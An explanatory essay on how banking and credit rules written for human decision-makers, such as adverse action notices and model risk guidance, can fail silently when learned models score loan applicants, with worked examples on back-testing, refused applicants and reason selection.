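# Where Rules Written for Human Judgment Stop Working Under Automated Decisions: Banking, Credit and Medicine

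## What do sector rules assume about human judgment, and how can a control fail silently?

Sector rules are the laws, regulations and official guidance that govern a single industry, such as banking or medical devices, rather than artificial intelligence (AI) in general. Many of them protect people through controls, which are required steps to prevent or catch a harm, such as a review, notice, test or report. Many of these controls date from a time when a person made the decision, and a good number work only if a person makes it. Banks, insurers and hospitals now give part of that work to learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules a programmer wrote. The old controls usually still apply, but it is harder to observe whether they still protect anyone.

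Suppose a woman asks a US bank for $15,000 to buy a used car. A loan officer reads her file, sees an unpaid debt and turns her down. The bank must then send her an adverse action notice, the letter US lenders use when they refuse credit or worsen its terms. The letter must either give the specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to ask for them. When a person has judged the file, the reasons must relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this duty.

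The rules rely on that officer in ways they mostly don't state. He knows, or can at least say, why he refused the applicant. She can call him and explain that the debt belongs to a stranger with the same name, and he can reopen the file. His supervisor can ask him to defend the refusal. If the same odd debt turns up in four files in a week, he may begin to suspect the credit bureau's data. If he refused her because she is a woman, a court can question him. If he is bad at his job, his mistakes affect only the dozen or so applicants he sees each day.

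When a model decides, the applicant fills in a form on the bank's website, software computes a score and compares it with a cut-off, and the refusal follows within a second. A letter still goes out on time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary covers scoring, and requires the lender to name factors that the system actually scored, even where the applicant may not see what they have to do with repaying a loan (the agency's own example is "age of automobile"). The paperwork is complete, but nobody has read her file, nobody who answers the phone knows why she failed, and no one is in a position to notice four odd files in a week. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes such a refusal on a bank's website, where the customer cannot see why the bank said no or whether its system turns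 away a disproportionate share of women.

### How a learned system reaches a decision

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two programs, the trainer and the screener, that people tend to lump together as "the algorithm". To screen loan applicants, a bank starts with records of what it knew about each past borrower on the day of application and whether the borrower repaid. Someone at the bank picks the outcome to predict, such as a payment more than 90 days late within two years. The trainer searches for the formula that best predicts that outcome across the old loans. That formula is the screener, the only one of the two programs used on new applicants, and it calculates a score from each applicant's details.

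The screener's rule comes from data, not from a programmer. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that reading the source code therefore teaches a reviewer very little, because the code contains the learning method, not the rule.

A lender turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold. Suppose the score is an applicant's estimated chance of defaulting on a car loan, and the bank refuses everyone above 10%. It would refuse an applicant at 10.4% and approve one at 9.6%, but if the threshold were 12%, it would approve both. Managers choose the threshold according to how much loss the bank will bear and how much business it wants; the data don't determine it. Some lenders also send applications with middling scores to an officer, which brings a person back into part of the process.

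A model's scores also become less accurate as conditions move away from those in the training data, a problem called drift. Suppose that in the years the training data cover, 10 of every 100 applicants with a score of 10% defaulted. Then interest rates rise, or a large local employer closes, and 16 of every 100 such applicants default. The formula and the threshold have not changed, but the bank now makes loans it meant to refuse. The bank will eventually see these errors in missed payments. Wrongful refusals are much harder to see, because an applicant who is refused never gets the chance to repay, so the mistake never appears in the repayment data. That was also true of the officer's refusals, although the applicant could at least call him. Retraining the model on newer loans can correct for drift, but it replaces the formula that the bank's experts tested with one they have not.

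### Silent failure, open violation and scope gap

In a silent failure, staff or software carry out and document a control that no longer catches what it was written to catch, and nothing signals the problem. For example, a rule may require a human to sign off on every refusal, but an employee signs several hundred an hour without opening a file. An open violation is simpler, as when a lender refuses an application and sends no notice. In a scope gap, a rule does not apply to a system because the system falls outside its definitions. For instance, US banking agencies left generative AI (software that produces text or images) out of the model risk guidance they issued in April 2026.

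Some silent failures are also violations. A lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, so the lender breaks the rule if its letter gives reasons other than the ones that drove the score. But nobody can tell this from reading the letter, and the letter still passes the usual check, which is whether it went out within 30 days and gave specific reasons. In other cases, possibly including the rapid signer, the firm has arguably complied with every word of the rule.

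Legal scholars described much of this before the present systems arrived. Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel wrote in 2006 that a legal principle always has an "imagined regulatory scene", the typical setting that makes it intelligible. Kaminski (2021) builds on their work in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, adding that technology can defeat a rule's goals without taking anyone out of the scene, because it changes what the people in it are able or likely to do. This point matters most for silent failure because the applicant, the bank and the letter are all still there.

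*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds: a need for special laws, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules whose justification rests on a premise that no longer holds. A scope gap is a case of a rule covering too little. Silent failure is closest to the fourth kind, but it is harder to notice, because people usually notice an obsolete rule when it gets in their way, and a control that has stopped working does not.

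### Who makes the rules, and how firmly they bind

In the United States, Congress passes statutes and agencies fill in the details through regulations that bind the firms they cover. The Dodd-Frank Act moved the power to write rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main statute against discrimination in lending, to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2011. The Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) reproduced the Federal Reserve's earlier regulation with only technical changes, and the Bureau invited public comment on it.

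Guidance describes what an agency regards as sound practice, and firms may depart from it. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued by the Federal Reserve with two other agencies, states that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for not complying. The agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Agencies can also withdraw guidance by announcement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models when it presented the revised guidance.

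A creditor that follows the official commentary on Regulation B in good faith is protected from civil liability, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2014) explains in the introduction. Because this protection depends on following the text, a lender has more reason to attend to the wording than to ask whether an applicant learned anything from the letter explaining its decision.

Agencies apply these rules mainly through examinations and enforcement actions. In a routine examination, agency staff read a bank's files, question its managers and give it their findings, mostly in confidence. An enforcement action is a formal step against a firm for breaking a rule, and it often ends in a settlement in which the firm does not admit wrongdoing. In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration does much of its work before a product reaches the market, often through 510(k) clearance, which requires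 a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. States add their own rules. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, counts seven states that, within a year, passed laws requiring human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement.

An examiner who checks only whether a step took place will pass a control that has failed silently, and an enforcement lawyer may never hear of the failure.

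### Seven assumptions about the person in the process

Early debate about AI and the law centered on what Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, calls the "substitution effect", the question of what the law should do when a machine replaces a human actor. Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that policymakers and courts rely on tools developed to oversee human decision-makers, and that these tools often fail when applied to computers. That claim is too broad to test easily. It is easier to test as seven narrower assumptions, though a single control may depend on several of them.

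1. A person can state the reasons. Whoever made the decision can say what decided it. In machine learning the rule emerges from the data, sometimes, as Kroll and colleagues note, in ways that no human can explain.

2. An expert can understand and challenge the method. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, finds this assumption in company law, where directors may rely on an expert because they can follow the expert's findings or ask for an explanation. A human expert can answer with a theory of cause and effect. With a black-box model, directors do not learn which variables mattered or how much. What they mostly get is a clue about which different input would have produced a different output.

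3. The tool stays as approved. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, trace this one to bank practice, which takes for granted that a model gives stable outputs between periodic reviews. A system that retrains every month breaks the assumption by design. A supplier can break it as well: an upgrade to a component that a fund licenses from a vendor can shift the results of a trading strategy without tripping a single alert, since no individual part is faulty.

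4. The user weighs the tool's advice independently. A signature protects someone only if the signer might have withheld it. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives two reasons why people go along with a computer's recommendation: it seems rational or even infallible, and following it lets them minimise their own responsibility. Automation bias is the usual term for accepting a machine's output without enough checking.

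5. Users notice errors and report them. The agencies behind the 2026 bank guidance expect business managers to question a model's methods when its outcomes surprise them. Surprise requires an expectation, though, and someone who no longer handles cases may not have one.

6. Human pace limits how many cases one mistake reaches. Drafters seldom wrote this down, because nobody needed to. Automation exists to apply the same rule to a great many cases, or to apply it extremely fast. A uniform error ought to be easier to find in a sample of files than one officer's occasional lapse, but it can do far more harm before anyone draws the sample.

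7. Someone had an intention, or can be at fault. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that where liability turns on intention, the use of AI programs might escape it, because current programs have no intentions in the human sense. They would hold the people and companies behind a program to objective standards such as reasonable care, and would allow nobody a lighter duty for having replaced an employee with software.

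Some of these assumptions are weaker than others. The assumption about pace fails as soon as a high-volume system goes live. Whether the assumption about stating reasons holds depends on which model a firm picks, and Kroll and colleagues observe that deploying a system nobody can interpret is itself a design choice. People were already falling short at judging independently and noticing errors long before decisions were automated.

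A failed assumption does not automatically call for a new rule, either. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves, partly because of the danger of regulatory capture. Ayres and Balkin's proposed remedy fits that view fairly well, since reasonable care and a principal's liability for an agent are old doctrines. But lawsuits under such doctrines generally begin when an injured person comes forward, and the woman who was refused the loan may not know that anything went wrong.

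### Was the loan officer any better?

The main objection to this argument is that it assumes too much of the loan officer, who may not know why he refused the applicant. Kleinberg and colleagues cite behavioural research suggesting that people often choose automatically and construct their reasons afterwards, and that they may be least aware of this when they feel sure of themselves. An officer who does know his reasons may lie about them. In either case his letter looks the same as an accurate one, so these notices could have been failing silently for as long as people have been writing them.

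Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, built a program to select applicants based on its staff's past decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff had done so. He says it matters a good deal whether we compare an algorithm with real human decisions or with those of an ideal world. For a control, the fair comparison is between what it caught when officers made the decisions and what it catches now, but the earlier figure is often unknown.

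Software can also make a weak control checkable. An investigator can change one detail of the woman's application and run the model again to see whether the refusal becomes an approval, which is impossible with the officer. The investigator can also find out what data the model was trained on and what outcome it was trained to predict. Kroll and colleagues describe techniques by which an organisation could commit to a rule in advance and later prove that it applied the rule in every case, although this would not show that the rule was a good one. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure unjustified disparities between similarly qualified members of different groups. The method works for both human and algorithmic decisions and does not require a finding about intent.

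This strong objection changes what counts as evidence of failure, because a flaw in the automated process proves little if the human process had the same flaw and it was harder to detect. But Kleinberg and colleagues expect the gains only if policy requires firms to store every component of the system, including training data, and to open it to examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is already. A lender that overwrites its old model each time it retrains cannot reproduce last June's refusals, and it no longer has an officer who might remember them.

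## Can bank model risk rules check a model that nobody can fully explain?

Banks are supposed to catch a bad credit model before using it on applicants, and large US banks have whole departments for this. These departments test, document, monitor and govern the quantitative models a bank relies on, which is called model risk management. For fifteen years the main US text on the subject was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), or SR 11-7. The OCC issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2011-12, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

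The agencies defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. The definition covers formulas that price bonds and formulas that score car loans. The agencies saw that a model can cause harm either because it contains basic errors or because people use a sound model for the wrong purpose. For example, a bank might apply a score built on customers with ten years of credit history to students.

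The main defence against both is validation, an assessment of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The agencies called its three core parts conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The guidance also covers who should do the checking and what records the bank should keep. All of this requires the validator to know certain things about the model, and some of them can't be known about a learned model, though fewer than one might expect.

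### What the 2011 guidance asked a validator to know

A validator judges a model's conceptual soundness by reading the documentation and the evidence for the chosen methods and variables, and by checking that the developers' judgments agree with published research and sound industry practice. For example, a traditional scorecard with twelve variables might give an applicant 15 points for five years in the same job. If the validator asks why, the developer can answer that people with long tenure lose their income less often, cite research, and acknowledge that this reasoning would be weaker in a town with one big employer. That caveat is as useful as the research because it helps the bank recognize when to stop trusting the score.

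Suppose a bank uses a learned model with 600 inputs that adds up the results of several hundred small decision trees. Its developer can still defend the training data, the outcome the model predicts and the learning method. But if the validator asks why it matters that an applicant opened her last account in March, the only answer may be that this detail helped to predict default among past borrowers. Without a reason, the validator loses one way to predict where the model will fail. The bank's developers can limit this loss by constraining the model so that, say, a higher income never worsens a score, or by choosing a simpler model with slightly worse predictions.

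Outcomes analysis works much better for a model that nobody can fully explain, because the validator doesn't need to understand the model. She compares its predictions with what happened, usually by back-testing on data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If 51 of 1,000 loans default, a black box that predicted 50 defaults passes the test, and a well-reasoned scorecard that predicted 30 fails it.

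In ongoing monitoring, the validator checks whether the bank still uses the model as intended and whether new products, customers or market conditions have undermined it. This requires knowing which model the bank approved and what its inputs and results normally look like. Much of this also works quickly on a learned model. If people with less than two years of credit history go from 8% to 15% of applicants, a report can show it within a week, long before anyone defaults. Retraining makes monitoring harder. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, but a model that is retrained every month goes through a dozen versions in that time. Developers who revise a scorecard can list the point values they changed, but retraining may change thousands of internal numbers while barely affecting most applicants' scores, so a list of those changes would be useless. The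 validator can learn more by running the same applicants through both versions and seeing whose scores changed.

The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. They wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a validator suspects that a new model treats self-employed applicants too harshly, and the developer replies that it catches 6% more defaults than the old one. If the model were a scorecard, they could argue about reasons, but with a learned model the validator mostly has to respond with more data, by testing the model on self-employed borrowers alone or building a rival model. She may well win the argument, but she needs the records, the computing time and a manager who will wait for the result. Influence has little to do with the technology,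 since a validator whom nobody listened to was just as ineffective in 2011.

The guidance also called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates. A bank can document quite fully how it built a learned model, but no document of readable length will explain how the model turns 600 inputs into one score. Banks were also expected to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. A bank can list a model without understanding it, but somebody has to notice that the model exists, which is harder when it comes inside purchased software.

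Purchased models had to pass the same validation as models the bank built itself. The bank often lacks a purchased model's code and training data because the supplier treats them as trade secrets. If the model is learned, the supplier may not be able to explain it either. The bank can still test the model's predictions on its own customers, so it again relies on outcomes analysis.

The agencies foresaw that a validation tool might not be available. They wrote that a bank without the data for a test should pay even more attention to the model's limitations, inform senior management fully, and consider steps such as adjusting the output or restricting the model's use. This advice is also sensible for an unexplainable model, but it only helps if the bank realises what it is missing.

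### The applicants who never appear in the test

Suppose 5,000 people apply to a lender for car loans in January 2024. The lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of default, refuses everyone above 10%, and funds 1,000 loans. The average estimate for those 1,000 borrowers is 5%, so the model predicts 50 defaults. Two years later 51 have defaulted, and the validator reports that the model is accurate.

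Now suppose 400 of the 4,000 refused applicants were good borrowers. Their real chance of default was 4%, but the model estimated it at 14% because they had recently moved to the country and had short credit files. Refused applicants never enter the repayment data, so the back-test would show the same 51 defaults among these 1,000 loans whether the model had wrongly refused nobody or 2,000 people.

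A little arithmetic shows how much is missing. The default rate for all 5,000 applicants, had the lender funded everyone, would be

0.2 × 5.1% + 0.8 × *r*

where *r* is the rate at which the 4,000 refused applicants would have defaulted. The repayment records contain nothing about *r*. If it were zero, the overall rate would be about 1%, and if it were 100%, the overall rate would be about 81%. Nobody would believe either extreme, and a lender has other information that narrows the range, but its own repayment records do not.

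The lender's accounts are lopsided in the same way. If the model wrongly approves 40 bad borrowers and each costs the lender $8,000, the lender loses $320,000 and somebody has to explain the loss to the finance director. If each of the 400 good borrowers it turned away would have brought in $900 after losses, the lender has forgone $360,000, but that amount doesn't appear in its books. The people who tune the model therefore hear only about the wrong approvals, and they will tend to make the model stricter.

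The wait for results adds to the problem. If "default" means a payment more than 90 days late within two years, the lender won't have full results for the January 2024 loans until January 2026. By then, a lender that retrains every month is using the 25th version of its model. The 2011 guidance asked banks to back-test at a frequency that matches the forecast horizon, here two years, which makes sense for a model that doesn't change. Lenders do watch for earlier signs, such as missed payments in the first six months, but these identify borrowers who were in trouble from the start and are less useful for predicting who will lose a job in month 20. Retraining doesn't help the 400 either, because each new version learns from funded loans, and hardly any of those went to people like them.

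This problem has little to do with whether anyone can explain the model, since the twelve-variable scorecard has it too. But explanation still matters, because the review of conceptual soundness depends least on repayment records of the three core parts of validation. A validator who reads that the scorecard deducts 40 points for a short credit file can ask on the first day, before any borrower defaults, whether that is reasonable for a recent immigrant. With a learned model, this kind of question is the hardest to ask, and back-testing can't make up for it because the bank doesn't see whether refused applicants would have repaid.

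Lenders have partial remedies. They can use the records of similar funded borrowers to estimate how refused applicants would have done, a technique called reject inference, but this assumes a resemblance that is in doubt. They can also buy credit bureau records on refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere. If 250 of the 400 found another lender and 240 of them repaid, that is strong evidence of a mistake, even though the other lenders picked those 250 and may have charged them different rates. Lending to a small random sample of refused applicants would give the clearest answer, but could cost the lender money.

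### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2. The OCC presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. Some differences are easy to miss without a side-by-side comparison of the two texts.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | "Complex" quantitative methods only; no simple arithmetic, deterministic rule-based processes, generative AI or agentic AI |
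| Model risk | Adverse consequences of decisions based on wrong or misused output | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Conceptual soundness | Design, supporting evidence, consistency with published research | Design and evidence, with interpretability measures or benchmarking where a review of theory is less practical |
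| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Varies with the model |
| Who validates | Generally staff with no stake in the result | Rigor matters more than organisational structure |
| Inventory | Models in use, in development or recently retired | Models in use or in development |
| Purpose of documentation | Let an outsider understand how the model operates | Support continuity, track problems and help fix them |

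The row on conceptual soundness matters most for unexplainable models. The agencies have kept this review and still describe sound practice as assessing and documenting a model's design, assumptions and data. But they accept that evaluating theoretical construction suits some models, while interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for others.

Interpretability measures estimate how strongly each input moves a model's scores, which can expose a bad dependency. If the month of application turns out to be the third most influential input, the validator knows that something is wrong. But these measures only describe what the model does. Unlike the developer's explanation about job tenure, they give the validator no reason to expect the same relationship to hold next year.

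Benchmarking means comparing a model's results with those of another model. In 2011 the agencies listed it as a tool for ongoing monitoring, and in 2026 they named it as a possible alternative to reviewing theory. Its value for the 400 refused borrowers depends on where the second model comes from. One trained on the same lender's funded loans would probably refuse most of the same people. A credit bureau's score, based on loans from many lenders, might approve 150 of them. The validator could then review those 150 files, whereas back-testing gave her none, but she still wouldn't know which model was right. The agencies' substitution realistically reflects what validators can do with a learned model, but it weakens validation most in the one area where theory was the only check that worked.

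The 2026 definition of model risk is also narrower. If each of the 400 borrowers found a loan elsewhere and paid $1,200 more for it, they would pay $480,000 more in total, and none of that would count as model risk. The lender's forgone $360,000 might count, if anyone measured it. Harm to applicants counts only indirectly, for example through the cost of a lawsuit or the agencies' view that models which help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally carry more risk. A bank may also judge a model immaterial because of its purpose and the size of the portfolio it affects. The bank then has to do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and check whether it has become more important. A model used for a small car-loan portfolio at a $300 billion bank could qualify as immaterial, even if the bank is the main lender in a rural county.

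The 2011 text had not protected applicants, however. It referred to adverse consequences in general, but its examples (financial loss, poor business decisions, damage to reputation) were all harms to the bank. Mistreating customers could count as a risk to the bank's reputation, but the Federal Reserve had already dropped reputational risk from its examination programs in June 2025. The OCC's decision to rescind its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring may matter more to applicants. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026), the 1997 guidance had an appendix on compliance issues in credit scoring as well as on the safety of the bank.

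The exclusions can leave part of a credit decision outside the guidance. The agencies apply their principles to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, which includes an ordinary learned credit score. (Agentic systems take actions, such as moving money, without a person approving each step.) If a lender uses a language model to estimate applicants' income from their bank statements and feeds the estimate into a learned score, the guidance covers the score but not the language model, although a mistake by either can lead to the same refusal. A validator who follows the guidance's remarks on data quality would still test the income figures. The agencies add in a footnote that a bank's own governance should determine the controls for any tool they left out.

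The sentence that bars supervisory criticism for non-compliance changed less than it seems to. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies support it by citing appendices to their own regulations, which since 2021 have stopped examiners from criticising banks merely for departing from guidance. The older tone is gone, however. The 2011 letter ended by telling all banking organizations to make their policies consistent with its "supervisory expectations". An examiner who wants to act must now show a violation of law or an unsafe practice, and a missing validation report no longer does much to show either.

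The agencies said in April 2026 that they would "in the near future" issue a request for information on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December, there was no sign that they had.

### The examiners' framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November, the OCC announced a framework in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of what it now calls super intelligence. The OCC defines the term, which comes from a September 2026 executive order, as the technologies that the law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. The term doesn't imply greater-than-human ability, so it includes a chatbot that answers questions about overdrafts. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers the rest.

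Its sixteen components fall under six pillars, which an examiner could apply to a software agent that collects loan documents and may approve loans of up to $5,000. Under *purpose*, the examiner looks at which actions the bank permits the agent to take, and under *risk*, at the consequences of a wrong approval. *Control* covers the safeguards against improper actions, from human review to cybersecurity. *Oversight* covers who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it. *Resilience* is the bank's ability to detect a failure, contain it and keep lending in the meantime. Under *assurance*, the examiner looks for evidence that the controls continue to work. This pillar comes closest to addressing silent failure, because a control can satisfy the other five on paper without working.

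The framework also illustrates how a bank could sort its uses of AI into risk tiers. The bank may classify each use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given the AI and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This is a good point, but it seems inconsistent with the April guidance, which excludes the simple agent both as a deterministic process and as an agent.

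Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, lists customer and financial impact, reversibility and explainability among the factors a bank might weigh when it classifies a use. The OCC's framework therefore gives examiners a reason to consider the customer when they review a chatbot, while the interagency guidance on ordinary credit scores defines risk by financial consequences. The framework also addresses several difficulties in validating learned models. Banks may adapt the frequency and independence of their checks to a system that updates continuously or gives different answers to the same question. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The OCC acknowledges that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law.

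The OCC deliberately used "may" or "could" almost throughout the document. It states that the document sets no supervisory expectations and creates no enforceable standards, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner who finds that nobody can switch off the $5,000 lending agent therefore cannot write that the bank has breached the framework, and has to argue that the arrangement is unsafe or breaks some other rule.

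Still, banks tend to prepare answers to questions they know examiners will ask, and Morrison Foerster recommends the document to clients as an insight into what examiners may consider. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators were already asking banks about AI during routine examinations. By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, six people told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that their umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for state examiners. Those materials may matter more to small banks than anything in SR 26-2, which federal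 agencies wrote for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### Two Sigma and the model that staff could edit

Bank guidance does not apply to investment firms, but a case involving one of them shows how model controls can fail. On 16 January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisers, announced a settlement with Two Sigma, a New York firm that invests clients' money with computer models. According to the SEC's order, employees had recognised by March 2019 that vulnerabilities in some of the models could hurt clients' returns, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. The mundane weakness was that staff could change the stored parameters of live models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, without approval. One employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments for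 clients that it would not otherwise have made.

Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and paid $90 million in penalties, which also settled a separate charge about whistleblower protections. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The failure came from human access to the models, not from a model that had learned something strange or that nobody could explain. A validator who perfectly understood the approved version would still have known nothing about the altered one, while a program that compared the live parameters with the approved ones every morning would have caught the first change within a day. The case is therefore evidence about monitoring and change control, but poor evidence about opacity. It suggests that a bank should secure its credit model's parameters before spending a year trying to interpret them.

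It also shows that a regulator can act under general duties without a rule on models. The SEC relied on investment advisers' obligations to adopt written compliance policies and supervise their staff, much as a bank supervisor can still rely on the ban on unsafe practices. However, the 400 refused borrowers have no equivalent of the clients' account statements or the firm's ability to calculate how much each fund had lost.

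### Removing a poor fit, or removing a check

The best argument for the April change is that the old guidance could itself cause failures that nobody notices. If a bank must review the theory behind a model that has no theory, its staff will write a long memorandum and an examiner will find it on file, but nobody will understand the model any better. Validating a model once a year is not much more useful if the model changes every month. On this view, the agencies replaced a requirement that validators could only pretend to meet with tests they can carry out.

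Banks had asked for something similar. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, urged the White House's science and technology office to support a risk-based approach to model risk that leaves room for innovation, and complained that unclear regulation creates barriers. Leaving out the newest systems does little to provide clarity, but supporters can reply that premature rules would have been worse. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) notes that regulators have signalled that generative and agentic AI move too fast for definitive guidance but still insist that banks address the risks. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

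Critics reply that the agencies removed a check without replacing it. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, asks whether bankers could name, without making a phone call, the individual (not a committee) who answers for each AI agent in their critical processes. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a broader complaint from the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat that recent policies have made it harder for examiners to criticise banks at all.

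The case for the change seems fairly strong for ordinary learned credit scores. The guidance still covers them at large banks, and a validator can learn more from interpretability measures and benchmarks than from an invented theory, even if these don't protect refused applicants. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about generative and agentic systems. The OCC offered nothing specific to those systems between April and November, and what it then published isn't binding on any bank. Both sides have little evidence because examination findings are mostly confidential. Outsiders can't count how many bad models the 2011 guidance stopped or how many have been missed since.

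British regulators chose an alternative to exclusion. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes methods whose output is qualitative, which leaves room for a language model that writes a credit assessment. Banks should also consider applying the relevant parts of their model risk framework to deterministic rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, so even a simple payment agent could be covered. Each bank must give a named senior manager overall responsibility for the framework. This falls short of the *American Banker* piece's demand for a named person for every agent, but it gives supervisors someone to contact. British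 validators still work from the same kind of repayment records as American ones, and SS1/23 does not require lenders to find out what happened to the people they refused.

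## Do the reasons given for a credit refusal still say why it was refused?

When a lender's records don't show that a refusal was wrong, the applicant may be the only person who can spot the mistake. The woman who wanted a car loan knows that the unpaid debt in her file belongs to a stranger, but she can't connect it with the refusal unless the lender tells her that it counted against her. In the United States, she would normally learn this from the adverse action notice. If the notice gives some other reason, she may spend a year fixing a problem that didn't cause the refusal.

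The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the refusal letter mentions only her right to reasons, she has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has another 30 to supply them. The lender must give the principal reasons and can't simply say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

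Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the letter must name it. If an application passes the scoring stage and an officer then turns it down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying whether she had lived at her address too briefly. The commentary sets no number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help, and letters typically give no more than four.

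The notice serves several purposes, which call for different information. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, trace it to efforts to prohibit discrimination, let people correct errors in their credit reports and teach them about managing their finances. They add that recent discussion has turned to whether the notice can help an applicant get a better decision next time. An applicant needs to know which item in her file to check if she is looking for an error, and which change would have mattered if she wants to improve her chances. A single notice seldom shows discrimination, because somebody has to compare many notices with many files to find it.

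A refusal letter can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and puts her monthly income at $1,900 instead of $2,900, which lowers her score enough that the lender refuses her. A letter that cites "income" gives the true reason, but it need not include the figure, so she would reasonably conclude that she earns too little.

### One score, two main reasons

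An officer can pick his reasons by recalling what bothered him about a file. In a scoring system every factor contributes some points, so the lender needs a method for deciding which factors were the principal ones. The commentary describes two. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which she fell furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The lender may use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either.

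A scorecard with two factors can show how much this choice matters. Applicants start with 100 points. They lose 1 point for each percentage point of card utilisation (the share of their credit card limits in use) and gain 5 for each year of credit history. The pass mark is 105. An applicant with 60% utilisation and 3 years of history scores 100 − 60 + 15 = 55, so the lender refuses her.

| | The applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants near the pass mark |
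|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Credit history | 3 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| Score | 55 | 120 | 110 |
| Her shortfall on utilisation | | 30 points | 50 points |
| Her shortfall on history | | 35 points | 5 points |

The applicant's main problem is a short credit history when she is compared with all applicants, but high credit utilisation, by ten to one, when she is compared with applicants near the pass mark. The lender has made no mistake in either case, and the commentary permits it to give either reason.

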